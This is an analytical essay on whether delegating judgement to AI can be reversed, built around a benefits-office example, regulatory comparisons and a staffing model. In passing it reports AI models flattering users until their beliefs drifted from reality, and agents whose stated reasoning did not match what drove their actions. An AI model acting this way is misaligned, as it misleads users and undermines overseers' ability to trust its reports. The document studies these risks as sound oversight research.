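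*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the calculator to make a similar contrast. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to understand when and how to apply it. AI systems can increasingly do both. If the caterer asks an AI to choose the menu, set the price and write the quote, she has less of her own thinking to compare with the result.

She would still notice if she lost money on the wedding. People can often detect a failure from its results without being able to do the work themselves. The director has never decided a claim, but if an appeal tribunal overturned four in ten of the office's refusals, she would know that something was wrong. The tribunal would have had to judge those claims, so noticing this kind of error does depend on judgement, but it need not be the judgement of the people who delegated.

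Criticism also has to come in time. Weizenbaum quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people might understand what a machine had done only long after it had finished, when their criticism no longer mattered. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a current version of this problem. AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, produce plans, messages and records faster than anyone can read them. The person in charge has to keep approving requests and eventually stops paying attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

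Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". If so, having a person check the AI's work would not solve the problem, because checking would weaken the skills it requires. But theirs is a position paper, and part of its evidence is programmers' own accounts and short studies such as the MIT essay experiment. They also believe it would help to pause at points where an overseer needs to think, rotate people before they tire, and have them deliberately practise the underlying skill. If these measures work, the decline comes from how people now use AI agents and is not an unavoidable result of delegating to them.

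### Wanting to change it

People may notice a fault and not mind. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them too readily. They also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In some of these conversations, users' beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality, and the users rated them favourably. A supplier that measured only satisfaction would conclude these conversations had gone well.

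This is a good reason not to use satisfaction to test whether a delegation is working. It is weaker evidence that people lose the wish to change, since people also enjoy flattery from friends, and many later regret listening to it.

Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, imagines people who still choose their goals but don't know how to achieve any of them without AI. The AI could then reshape their goals too, through recommendations and nudges. He compares these people to a master who depends on slaves for everything and so is not free either.

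The first part of this seems compatible with wanting change. Airline passengers can't fly a plane, but they still often complain about airlines. The second part would be more serious. A claimant's anger at losing her flat does not come from the AI system, and removing it would take a great deal of persuasion. But a director who gets all her information about the system from the system might never hear of the claimant, so she would have no occasion to act on her values even though they hadn't changed.

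So people need less technical judgement to want to reverse a delegation than to notice a subtle error. They can still want to reverse it after losing nearly every relevant skill, provided they find out what is happening, though others may not be obliged to listen to them.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling. They describe two things that keep economies, cultures and governments working roughly in people's interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. The other is institutions' need for people. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave even some autocratic rulers a reason to build schools. Companies need workers, who can then afford to buy what companies sell.

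Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much the second way has mattered, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI did most of the work, a government could get most of its revenue from taxing AI companies' profits and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Firms that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to firms that didn't. The winners could then spend money influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist. All this could happen while the economy grew and most people felt prosperous.

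In the benefits office, the original sixty caseworkers could have stopped every decision by going on strike. If the remaining twenty-five went on strike today, calls would go unanswered and appeals would wait, but the system would keep deciding new claims. Even if the caseworkers knew exactly what was wrong with the system and badly wanted it changed, they would have less power to insist than the original sixty had.

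Unlike the argument about self-correction, this one doesn't require anyone's judgement to get worse, although both end with people unable to go back. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, keeping people skilled would not be enough to keep a delegation reversible. They would also need votes, legal rights, money or work that others could not do without.

Kulveit and colleagues recognise that institutions have often treated people terribly. But those institutions relied on people, which gave their victims some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check on institutions, and conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

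Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that their account contains only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, a society slides towards disaster and nobody puts up meaningful opposition. He finds this implausible because new technologies have usually provoked conflict, and people have changed the technologies as well as adapting to them.

He adds that people respond to what they believe is coming. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their influence might organise against this while they still have some, so the forecast could help prevent that loss. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and thinks it could happen before such AI exists.

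Jedlička's description is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that they might not, because increasingly wealthy companies would also be influencing governments and culture. Still, they explain how resistance could fail in much more detail than how it could succeed. Jedlička makes a good case that there will be opposition, but not that it will win. Some of the other social forces he lists, such as lock-in and people's attachment to AI systems, would make a reversal harder. He also describes his historical comparisons as mainly a way to draw attention to patterns.

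Both papers leave the outcome somewhat open, and their disagreement is largely about whether people would resist soon enough. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, opposition should be most effective while institutions still need human work. Sixty caseworkers threatening to strike have more leverage than twenty-five, so waiting until the harm is obvious could weaken opposition even if everybody then agreed about the harm.

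### Knowledge that each generation has to learn again

People who notice a failure and have the power to act still need to know how to do the work. Weizenbaum pointed out that people don't pass knowledge on unchanged. Because they die, each generation has to rebuild it, dropping some errors and adding some discoveries. A computer system that nobody can abandon may only grow. He feared a world in which earlier generations had settled what counted as a fact and nobody reopened the question.

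Teaching helped the benefits office notice cases that the rules didn't clearly settle. When a veteran explained the rule about people who sleep in two homes, a trainee might ask how it applied to a night-shift nurse who sleeps at her mother's between shifts. Sometimes the veteran had no good answer and wrote to the ministry. After the office dropped the course, fewer people asked such questions because nobody had to explain the rule to a beginner.

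The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a related argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that about a hundred billion people have together spent a trillion years learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. Until now, each generation had to do this because a book is useless until somebody understands it. If machines can both store and apply knowledge, people lose a practical reason to learn, and Russell thinks this would be very hard to reverse.

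Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline could start before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to decide benefit claims in ten years has little reason to study welfare law today, and a college has little reason to teach it. The resulting shortage of caseworkers would give offices another reason to buy AI.

Machines have removed the practical need for some skills that people still learn, but these are mostly skills that people enjoy. Chess players, for example, still study openings, although a phone can beat any of them. Few people are likely to learn the rules on housing benefit for pleasure, so a society that wanted to keep this knowledge would probably have to pay people to learn it.

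Weizenbaum's description fits current AI less well in one respect: suppliers retrain and replace their models, so the rules inside them are not fixed forever. But replacing a model corrects a mistake only if somebody has found it. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, so approvals from inattentive overseers could teach a system to repeat its errors. If the supplier trained the next version on the benefits office's unchallenged decisions, the new system could repeat the misreading of the two-homes rule.

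### Judgement is many skills

Nobody delegates all of their judgement, but the argument treats it as one thing that people either keep or give away. The director has delegated decisions about claims, but she still judges whether a supplier is honest, whether a manager is hiding bad news, and whether a complaint deserves an investigation. She could keep these skills even if nobody in the office could decide a claim, and she would need them to replace the system.

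Delegating one kind of judgement also weakens it only for some people and tasks. In the studies described earlier, endoscopists working without AI found fewer growths after AI arrived than before, while senior patent lawyers did better unaided reviews after working with an AI tool.

The range of tasks people use a system for makes a difference. Software that decides housing claims cannot affect the director's practice at judging suppliers. A general assistant could affect it if she also asked it to compare bids, summarise complaints and draft her questions for the managers. Even if she delegated none of these tasks entirely, she might get less and less practice at forming an opinion before reading the AI's.

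Careful use can limit the damage. *AI as Part of Self* recommends that people ask AI systems for justifications, expect them to signal uncertainty, and consult a variety of sources. It also highlights *source monitoring*, the ability to remember where a belief came from, which is especially important for reversing a delegation. When a newspaper turns out to have invented a story, readers who remember where they read it can stop believing it. But if a caseworker learned some rules from the law and others from an AI's explanations, and no longer remembers which, she can't tell which ones to discard when the system turns out to be wrong, and may keep making its mistakes after the office has switched it off.

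### When the aid is part of the thinker

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. For the notebook to count, they say, Otto must always have it with him, be able to consult it easily, and trust what he finds there without stopping to question it.

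On this view, a caseworker who reliably thinks with an AI system may not have lost any judgement, because her judgement now takes place partly in her head and partly in the software. *AI as Part of Self* notes that writing and numerals also took over mental work, and that people often responded by reorganising and specialising what they did in their heads. Someone who insisted on unaided thinking would have to give up pen and paper too.

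Even if this is right, and we have reason not to care exactly where thinking happens, the combined thinker still needs a way to find and correct its mistakes. If somebody changes the address in Otto's notebook, he walks to the wrong street, sees no museum, and asks a passer-by. He can check the notebook against what he sees. If he also needed the notebook to tell him what a museum looks like, he might mistake another building for the museum. The automatic trust that makes the notebook part of Otto's mind also makes him less likely to look for errors in it.

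### Trusting experts

People already delegate important judgements to other people, and doing so isn't dangerous in itself. A patient with chest pain, for example, can't assess a cardiologist's reasoning, but following the cardiologist's advice is usually the most sensible thing he can do.

Green answers that when we delegate a job to a person, someone still knows how to do it and can explain it. The patient can also ask another cardiologist. If the first one is incompetent, colleagues may notice, and a court can call expert witnesses. Although the patient no longer judges his own heart condition, society can still judge cardiologists. Delegating to AI could be just as safe as long as enough people can still do the work. It would be less safe if every cardiologist relied on the same system, because a second opinion would then come from the same source as the first.

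Human experts can share a mistake too. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and a doctor giving a second opinion would often have bled the patient as well. Weizenbaum's own article describes how the microscope helped to change this. It let people see microorganisms, which prepared the way for the germ theory of disease and, more generally, made it more acceptable to question established authority. He used the example to show that technologies have large indirect effects, but it also shows that a technology can make people better at correcting their beliefs.

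AI could do the same for the benefits office by comparing thousands of old decisions. It could find that two caseworkers had treated similar claimants differently for years, which no appeal would have revealed. Buchanan argued in 1976 that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and people can question its assumptions. Today's systems produce such explanations easily, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning doesn't always match what drove its actions. An explanation is therefore most useful to someone who can check it against the case file.

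### The committee that asks the AI

Suppose the ministry appoints a committee of five to decide whether the office should keep its AI system. None of the members has ever decided a claim. They have the same system summarise the complaints, review a sample of refusals and recommend what to do, and it recommends that the office keep it.

This can go wrong even if the system has no interest in its own survival. It misread the two-homes rule when it refused those 340 claims, and it will probably misread the rule the same way when it reviews them. The review can still find other errors, such as a mistyped date or two identical claims with different outcomes. An AI checking its own work is much more likely to catch slips like these than a misunderstanding that affects both the decision and the check.

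How much the committee learns by asking the system whether to keep it depends on how differently a sound system and a faulty one would answer. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is seriously faulty. A sound system would recommend keeping itself 95% of the time, and a seriously faulty one 90% of the time. A favourable recommendation would lower the probability of a serious fault only to about 19%, while an unfavourable one would raise it to about 33%. The question is therefore worth asking, but the committee will probably get a favourable answer and learn almost nothing from it.

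Now suppose the two veterans who hear appeals decide a sample of claims without seeing the system's answers, and the committee compares the results. A sound system would pass this test 90% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. A pass would reduce the probability of a serious fault to about 5%, and a failure would raise it to 67%. The veterans may be less accurate than the system overall, but their answers are still informative because they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the system for the same reasons.

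Asking an AI about itself is not uniquely circular. People can't assess their own judgement without using it either, and a panel of veteran caseworkers would struggle to find an error that all of them had learned in training. But people can compare their judgement with other people's and with what happens afterwards. The committee could do the same by reading tribunal rulings, interviewing refused claimants, or running a different supplier's system on the same files. A second system would help less if its developers had trained it on the first one's decisions.

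The committee also has to decide how many wrong refusals it would accept in return for same-day answers. No set of old files contains the correct answer. This decision is closer to what Weizenbaum called choosing, and even a very accurate system could only predict what would follow from each option.

### The version that survives

The argument fails as a claim about all judgement, because people who delegate one kind keep others, outsiders can notice what they miss, and some tools make them better judges. The two examples support the narrower claim that delegating a judgement can take away the means of correcting it when three conditions hold together. The technology supplies both the decisions and most of the evidence about whether they are right, serious errors don't show in the results, and nobody independent keeps both the skill to find those errors and the power to act on them.

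The caterer is safe because she can check the results against her own estimate and her bank balance. The committee has no such checks, and the more it relies on the system, the less likely it is to find a reason to stop. Judgement is a special case mainly because this happens more easily with it than with arithmetic or navigation. People usually notice a wrong total or a wrong turning eventually, but a wrongly refused claim can go unnoticed for years because it looks like a correctly refused one.

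The benefits office has not reached that point, because it still has two veterans who can decide claims from the file, and a tribunal can overrule it. It would reach that point if the veterans retired without successors and the tribunal, facing its own backlog, started using the same system to hear appeals.

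## How laws and regulators test whether a function can be taken back

The director may never learn how close her office is to that point unless somebody makes her check. Some laws already require other organisations to make similar checks. Banks in the European Union must plan how they would leave a technology supplier, American policy calls for agencies to keep enough staff to control the work they contract out, and Canadian departments must grade automated decisions partly by how reversible their effects are.

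### Leaving a technology supplier

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), has applied since January 2025. It covers the technology services that banks, insurers and other financial firms buy, such as cloud storage. Firms must have an exit strategy for any service that supports a critical or important function. Article 28, reproduced in *Chapter V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the strategy to allow for risks such as the supplier failing.

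The firm also needs an *exit plan*, a documented and tested plan for moving the outsourced function to another provider or back in-house. DORA requires firms to review these plans periodically and to be able to leave a provider without disrupting their business or giving customers a worse service.

Each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, using a form in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024). For services that support a critical or important function, the firm rates how easily it could replace the supplier, on a four-step scale from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable". It records whether it has an exit plan and whether it has identified another supplier. It also rates bringing the service back in-house as easy, difficult or highly complex.

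That last rating is close to what the director wants to know, but it is crude. The firm chooses the rating and defines the three options itself. It can't answer "impossible" or say that it has never looked into the matter, though both kinds of answer are available elsewhere on the form. The form has a field for the date of the supplier's last audit but none for the date of the exit plan's last test, so an untested plan still counts as a "yes".

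Suppose a bank uses a supplier's AI system to decide small-business loans and has let its loan officers go. It has found a second supplier with a similar system, so it can truthfully record in the register that the first is easily substitutable and that it has an exit plan. It would have to rate bringing the work in-house as highly complex. But a supervisor reading the register could not tell whether the bank lacked computers, which it could buy, or people who knew how to judge a loan.

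A bad rating alone does not oblige the bank to change anything. Supervisors use the registers to monitor firms and to decide which suppliers are so important that EU authorities should oversee them directly. As a last resort, they can order firms to suspend or end their use of such a supplier, though they would presumably hesitate if the firms had no alternative.

In 2024, the EU's financial supervisors held a trial run of the registers with about 1,000 firms. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. Firms have had time to improve since then. But the checks covered problems such as missing or inconsistent entries, so a register could pass all of them even if a rating of "easy" was far too optimistic.

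Banks have had similar duties for longer under the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing. Mondaq's *Third Party Risk Management* (2025) describes outsourcing as, essentially, having another party perform a function the firm would otherwise perform itself. A bank that outsources a critical or important function must be able to do at least one of three things within a suitable time: move it to another provider, take it back, or stop the business that depends on it.

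The option to stop makes sense for a bank, which can stop making car loans if it can no longer assess them, but not for a benefits office, which has to keep deciding claims. A bank also doesn't have to be able to take outsourced work back if it can move that work to another provider.

The European Banking Authority is due to replace its 2019 guidelines. In July 2025 it published a draft covering services other than technology (*The EBA launches consultation on its draft Guidelines on third-party risk management*, 2025). In February 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected the final version by April, or possibly later, followed by a grace period of probably two years for firms to update their contracts. Many contracts will therefore reflect the 2019 version for some time.

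### Work that a government keeps for itself

American policy has stricter requirements about people. In 2011, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), part of the White House budget office, issued Policy Letter 11-01 to tell agencies which work they may contract out.

The letter reserves "inherently governmental" functions for federal employees. These include making value judgements about entitlements and making decisions that significantly affect a person's life, liberty or property, so ruling on a difficult housing claim would probably qualify. A contractor may gather information and recommend a decision if an official can override it. But the contractor's work must not be so close to the final product that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision.

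Something like that happened in the benefits office when the caseworkers stopped checking. The letter might not have prevented it, because OFPP wrote about contractors' staff, and an agency could argue that it had bought a tool and that its own employees still made the decisions.

OFPP treats other work as "critical" if an agency needs it to carry out its mission and stay in control of its operations. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must keep "sufficient internal capability", including enough trained employees to understand what it requires, think of alternatives and manage the contractor. If the contractor defaults, the agency must be able to carry on with its own staff, another contractor or both.

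The letter also tells agencies to give their own employees enough work to build knowledge and skills and to retain institutional knowledge. This addresses both deskilling and never-skilling, since veterans stay in practice and newcomers have real cases to learn from. OFPP leaves each agency to decide, case by case, how much work is enough. That is reasonable given how different their work is, but it makes it easy for an agency to settle for very little.

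An agency has to assess its internal capability before it signs a contract for a critical function, and OFPP tells it to keep reviewing the work afterwards. If it relies too heavily on contractors, it should plan to hire or train people and find the money for them. If a contractor is doing work reserved for government and closer supervision can't restore control, the agency must bring the work back in-house on an accelerated schedule. But OFPP's letter creates no rights enforceable in court, so a claimant could not sue an agency for letting its expertise disappear.

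The ban on contracting out reserved functions also appears in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. The edition of *7.503 Policy* (2026) that took effect in March 2026 requires an agency to determine in writing that a proposed contract includes no such functions. *FAR Overhaul*, the model text for a planned rewrite, keeps both the ban and the written determination. Neither version of the section includes the letter's requirement for internal capability in critical functions, so the requirement most relevant to keeping skills has weaker legal backing than the ban.

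Another proposed change, described in the Federal Register (2026), would drop a clause on the "right of first refusal of employment". The clause gives government employees who lose their jobs to a contract the first chance at suitable jobs with the contractor. Without it, more of them might leave the field, and an agency that later wanted the work back would have fewer experienced people to rehire.

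Staff cuts can also undermine the capability that OFPP wants agencies to keep. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department requested about 48,400 fewer civilian posts than in the 2025 financial year, a cut of 5.9%. GAO discusses the parts of the department that manage and audit contractors, among others. An agency that loses its contract managers will find it harder to notice that it depends too much on a contractor, and harder still to reduce that dependence. However, a smaller workforce isn't necessarily less skilled, and some posts may have been unnecessary.

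### Grading decisions by how easily they can be undone

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the country's Treasury Board issued in 2019, deals with the effects of decisions instead of contracts. Before a federal department starts using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four levels:

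| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Likely to be reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person |

A department that wants to use a system at the highest level also needs the Treasury Board's approval.

Reversibility affects the level less than the table suggests. One question is directly about whether the effects are reversible, but the level depends on the total score across dozens of questions on topics such as the data and the people affected. A department with enough safeguards can also deduct 15% from the score. A system with irreversible effects can therefore be rated below level IV.

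The result also depends on how far ahead the department looks. When a claim is wrongly refused, one official might think only about paying the money back later, while another might think about the flat the claimant could lose in the meantime. They could give different answers in good faith.

As issued in 2019, the directive required contingency plans or backup systems at the two higher levels in case a system failed. It also required training for staff at those levels in the system's design and operation, but a caseworker could complete that training without deciding a claim by hand.

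Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add uses of AI to the list of "high-risk" systems, which face stricter rules. One of the factors the Commission must weigh is whether the outcomes are "easily corrigible or reversible". Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This restriction is sensible, because a supplier could otherwise argue that any harm was reversible as long as somebody could pay compensation.

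The Commission makes this assessment for a whole category of uses, so individual offices don't have to repeat it. AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits is already on the list, so an EU office with a system like the director's would fall under the stricter rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. The overseers should also be aware that people tend to trust automated answers too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

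These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

When they do apply, Article 14 will help an office stop its system and reverse individual decisions. It will not ensure that the office has enough people to decide claims afterwards. The requirement for competence is more promising, but people who were competent when appointed may not stay so if oversight erodes their skills, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. An employer could also satisfy the requirement on paper with a course about the software.

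American agencies have a comparable arrangement. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires minimum safeguards for AI that seriously affects people, including testing before use, human oversight and a way to appeal. National Law Review reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has authorized its chief AI officer to suspend or end uses that do not meet these requirements.

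Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking major actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement must list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources. Since Congress amended the law in 2023, agencies have had to list only commitments of federal resources.

The US Forest Service distinguishes irreversible losses from irretrievable ones. If a mine removes copper from public land, the loss is irreversible because copper is not renewable. If a ski run replaces trees for thirty years, foresters can replant them later, but the thirty years of timber growth are irretrievable. Similarly, the benefits office might be able to reverse its loss of skill by training new caseworkers, but the years in which few people could catch the system's mistakes are irretrievable for claimants.

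An agency that discloses an irreversible loss may still go ahead. The Supreme Court has long held that the law requires agencies' decisions to be informed but not necessarily wise, and in 2025 it told lower courts to give agencies considerable leeway over what their statements cover. Disclosure may help anyway, because opponents learn what would be lost while the agency can still change its mind. For a core function, the equivalent would be a public statement, made before the handover, of the skills the organisation expected to lose. None of the rules on outsourcing or AI described here requires such a statement.

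### Changing telephone suppliers

Few studies have measured whether organisations that pass these tests can take a function back. Audits of public bodies that tried to leave a contract are more informative, because auditors could compare the plan with what happened.

GAO examined six American agencies that had to move their telecommunications from expired contracts to a new one. They finished more than three years after the September 2022 deadline, which had already been revised. The General Services Administration, which runs the contracts, kept extending the old ones to avoid cutting off services. The suppliers could raise prices during the extensions, and the price of the largest set of old contracts rose by 206% for these agencies between February and March 2025.

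The agencies were only replacing one supplier with another and did not have to relearn how to run a telephone network. They had known for years that the old contracts would end, but they still could not leave on time. A bank that records its supplier as easily substitutable may also be underestimating how hard it is to switch. An exit plan should include the cost of leaving late, since a supplier has little reason to offer good terms to a customer that has decided to leave but can't.

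This experience could help agencies buying AI, if they keep a record of it. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) found that federal agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. It recommends that agencies apply lessons from each purchase to the next.

### Probation in England and Wales

Probation officers supervise people who are serving sentences in the community or have left prison. They judge how dangerous each person is, whether they are keeping to their conditions, and when to send them back to court or prison. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice divided this work in England and Wales. A public National Probation Service supervised the highest-risk people, and 21 new companies supervised low- and medium-risk people. In 2015 mostly private owners took over the companies, under contracts that tied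 part of their pay to whether reoffending fell.

The companies earned less than they had expected, so the ministry changed the contracts to keep the companies going. In 2018 it decided to end the contracts 14 months early. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found in *Transforming Rehabilitation: Progress review* (2019) that the ministry would pay at least £467 million more than the original contracts required, because it had tried to stabilise the companies and had decided to end the contracts early. That figure does not include the cost of later moving the work back into the public sector.

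When Working Links, which ran three of the companies, collapsed in February 2019, the first response was to transfer its contracts to a competitor, and supervision continued. Both DORA and OFPP accept this kind of fallback. The transfer did not solve the wider problem, though, and that spring the chief inspector of probation called the whole model "irredeemably flawed".

In May 2019 the ministry announced that the public service would take over the supervision of all offenders. It did so in June 2021, which is quite fast for a service of this size. The ministry had two advantages that the benefits office lacks. The National Probation Service had never stopped supervising people or training officers, and thousands of the companies' employees moved to the public service, where many continued to supervise the same people.

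The probation service still performed poorly after the work was taken back. The National Audit Office reported in 2025 that the service had met only about a quarter of its performance targets in 2024–25, down from about half in 2021–22, and was badly short of staff. Probation officers typically need 15 to 21 months to qualify, and longer to become good at hard cases, so the service could not quickly replace those who had left.

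We can't tell how much of this the outsourcing caused, because the pandemic disrupted the service, prisons were releasing people early to free up space, and the public side already had too few officers before 2021. The case shows that a government can reverse an outsourcing contract at considerable expense, but that doing so does not automatically restore the quality of the work.

Probation is probably also a best case for anyone hoping to take work back from an AI system, because the people who knew how to do the job came back with it when the contracts ended. If the benefits office ends its contract, the supplier has no caseworkers to transfer. Even if the office received every file and every record of past decisions on the final day, it would still have only its own twenty-five people.

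### Reversing a contract, a decision or a loss of skill

Most of these rules protect an organisation's ability to reverse a contract or a decision, and only one clearly protects people's ability to do the work.

| Rule | Can the organisation leave the contract? | Can someone undo a decision or its effects? | Can people still do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Requires a tested exit plan | Not covered | Covered only by a rating for bringing the service in-house |
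| European Banking Authority guidelines, 2019 | Requires a way to move the work, take it back or stop it | Not covered | Required only if the bank relies on taking the work back |
| OFPP's Policy Letter 11-01 | Requires a way to continue if a contractor defaults | Requires that officials can override contractors | Requires enough in-house work to build skills |
| Canada's directive | Requires contingency plans for higher levels, as issued in 2019 | Grades systems partly by reversibility | Requires training on the system |
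| EU AI Act, Articles 7, 14 and 26 | Requires a way to stop the system | Requires that overseers can reverse outputs | Requires competent overseers |
| US environmental statute | Not covered | Requires disclosure of irreversible commitments | Not covered |

Regulators understandably concentrate on contracts and decisions, because an inspector can check a contract's end date or a decision's file at a desk. Testing whether staff can still judge a claim means giving them claims to judge, which takes time and may embarrass their employer. For many services, it also doesn't matter much whether staff could do the work themselves. Bank customers care whether their records are safe, and nobody needs the bank's staff to be able to keep those records on paper.

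The omission is more serious for a core function, because the other two kinds of reversal then depend on skill. Article 14 enables an overseer to reverse a wrong refusal, but she will do so only if she can recognise one. An exit plan may include bringing claims back in-house, but that can't work without people who know how to decide them. Once its two veterans retire, the benefits office could comply with every rule about contracts and decisions and still be unable to correct those 340 refusals.

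Better rules on changing suppliers could make the loss of skill more likely. If the director knows that she could replace her AI system with a competitor's in a month, she has less reason to pay for a trained team. Offices would then depend less on any one supplier but, as a group, more on AI. That would be reasonable if the competing systems made different mistakes and somebody outside the offices could still judge claims, but not if the systems all misread a rule in the same way, because changing suppliers would not remove the error.

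A law can require practice of a particular skill, as it does in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2013 notice was only advisory, but since 2019 airlines have had to follow a rule that requires simulator training in manually flying a departure and an arrival. The rule covers a fairly narrow set of skills. It is easier to apply than an equivalent rule for benefit claims would be, because an instructor can see whether a pilot has strayed from the assigned altitude. An inspector of benefits offices would need old files, agreement on the right decisions, and an assessor who had reached those decisions without the AI system.

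## Applying the test to AI used for judgement

A benefits office doesn't have to wait for an inspector to find out whether its staff could take the work back. The director can run a test of her own, in six steps:

1. Name the function, and say who has to be able to perform it: each caseworker, the office, or somebody in the country.
2. Measure how well people perform it without the AI.
3. Count the people who can still do the work, and the people who can still teach it.
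4. Estimate how long it would take to restore the capacity, and at what cost.
5. Rehearse losing the AI.
6. Decide beforehand what result would halt further delegation.

Naming the function matters because "deciding claims" is ambiguous. The director might want staff who can decide every claim by hand, decide the urgent ones during an outage, or catch the system's wrong refusals. She would need far more staff to decide every claim than to catch errors.

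### Measuring judgement without the AI

People's results with the AI running don't reliably show what they can do alone. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people consistently scored higher while using AI than they did afterwards without it. The office therefore has to switch the system off for the test and use claims that the caseworkers haven't seen before.

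It also has to count false alarms, since a caseworker who objects to every refusal will catch all the wrong ones. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a measure from signal detection theory, which deals with how well people can tell two kinds of case apart. Suppose the office collects 100 refusals that experts agree were right and 100 that contain a known error, and mixes them up. The measure, d′, is:

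d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong refusals that the caseworkers catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct refusals that they object to. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 5% becomes −1.645. If the caseworkers catch 50% of the wrong refusals and object to 5% of the correct ones, their d′ is 1.645. To catch 90% without raising the false-alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 2.93.

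Gan and Gan then square d′ because, in their model, the squares from independent sources of evidence add together. In their illustration, people with no training in the task score 0.25 on this squared scale. Subtracting that 0.25 leaves 2.46 for the caseworkers' expertise, while the director needs 8.31, more than three times as much. If she had looked only at the percentages, she might have thought her staff were more than halfway there.

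A test of 200 cases is large enough to distinguish these two levels of skill but too small to reveal a slow decline. It also measures only whether caseworkers can spot the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. The misreading of the two-homes rule would not be in the test if nobody had noticed it. The office should therefore have its experts decide a random sample of recent claims as well, working from the file. Running the AI system on the same claims would show whether it has got worse without anyone noticing, for instance because a new law has changed the work.

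### Counting the people who are left

Suppose a larger benefits office receives 10,000 simpler claims a month. Each caseworker decides 100 a month, so the office needs 100 caseworkers. Then its AI supplier withdraws, and the office cannot find another. Each remaining expert can train two newcomers every six months, but decides only 50 claims a month while teaching.

With 40 experts left, the office decides 2,000 claims a month and another 8,000 pile up. After six months it has 120 caseworkers and a backlog of 48,000.

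With five experts, it decides 250 claims a month at first. If everyone who has learned the work also teaches, it has 15 caseworkers after six months, 45 after a year and 135 after eighteen months. The backlog grows by 58,500 claims in the first six months, 55,500 in the second and 46,500 in the third, a total of 160,500.

| Experts left | Time until the office has 100 caseworkers | Backlog at that point | Further time to clear the backlog |
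|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 months | 48,000 | 24 months |
| 5 | 18 months | 160,500 | 46 months |
| 0 | Depends on outside help | Grows by 10,000 a month | Unknown |

Even if all the new caseworkers stay on after the emergency, as the last column assumes, the office with five experts would need more than five years to get back to normal. But losing the last few experts does the most harm. A single expert could in principle restore the office in two and a half years, because the number of caseworkers triples every six months. An office with no experts must hire them from elsewhere or persuade retired ones to return.

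These figures are invented, and real ones would probably be worse. The Social Security Advisory Board (2025) describes the American state agencies that decide who qualifies for disability benefits. New examiners there need more than two years to become proficient. The number of examiners was similar in 2018 and 2021, but decisions fell by 20%. Government actuaries attributed this to a 21% drop in fully trained examiners deciding claims, which occurred because the agencies had moved experienced staff to teaching. The pandemic may also have contributed.

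If training took two years instead of six months, the office with 40 experts would need two years to recover its capacity and would build up a backlog of 192,000 claims. The office with five experts would need six years and would build up a backlog of 642,000. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, since trainees would decide some claims before they became fully proficient.

Caseworkers also leave their jobs, and the American agencies lost an average of 19% of their full-time examiners each year, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Disability Determination Service's 21 Percent Productivity Decrease* (2025). At that rate, the staff would have grown from five experts to about 98 caseworkers after eighteen months, instead of 135.

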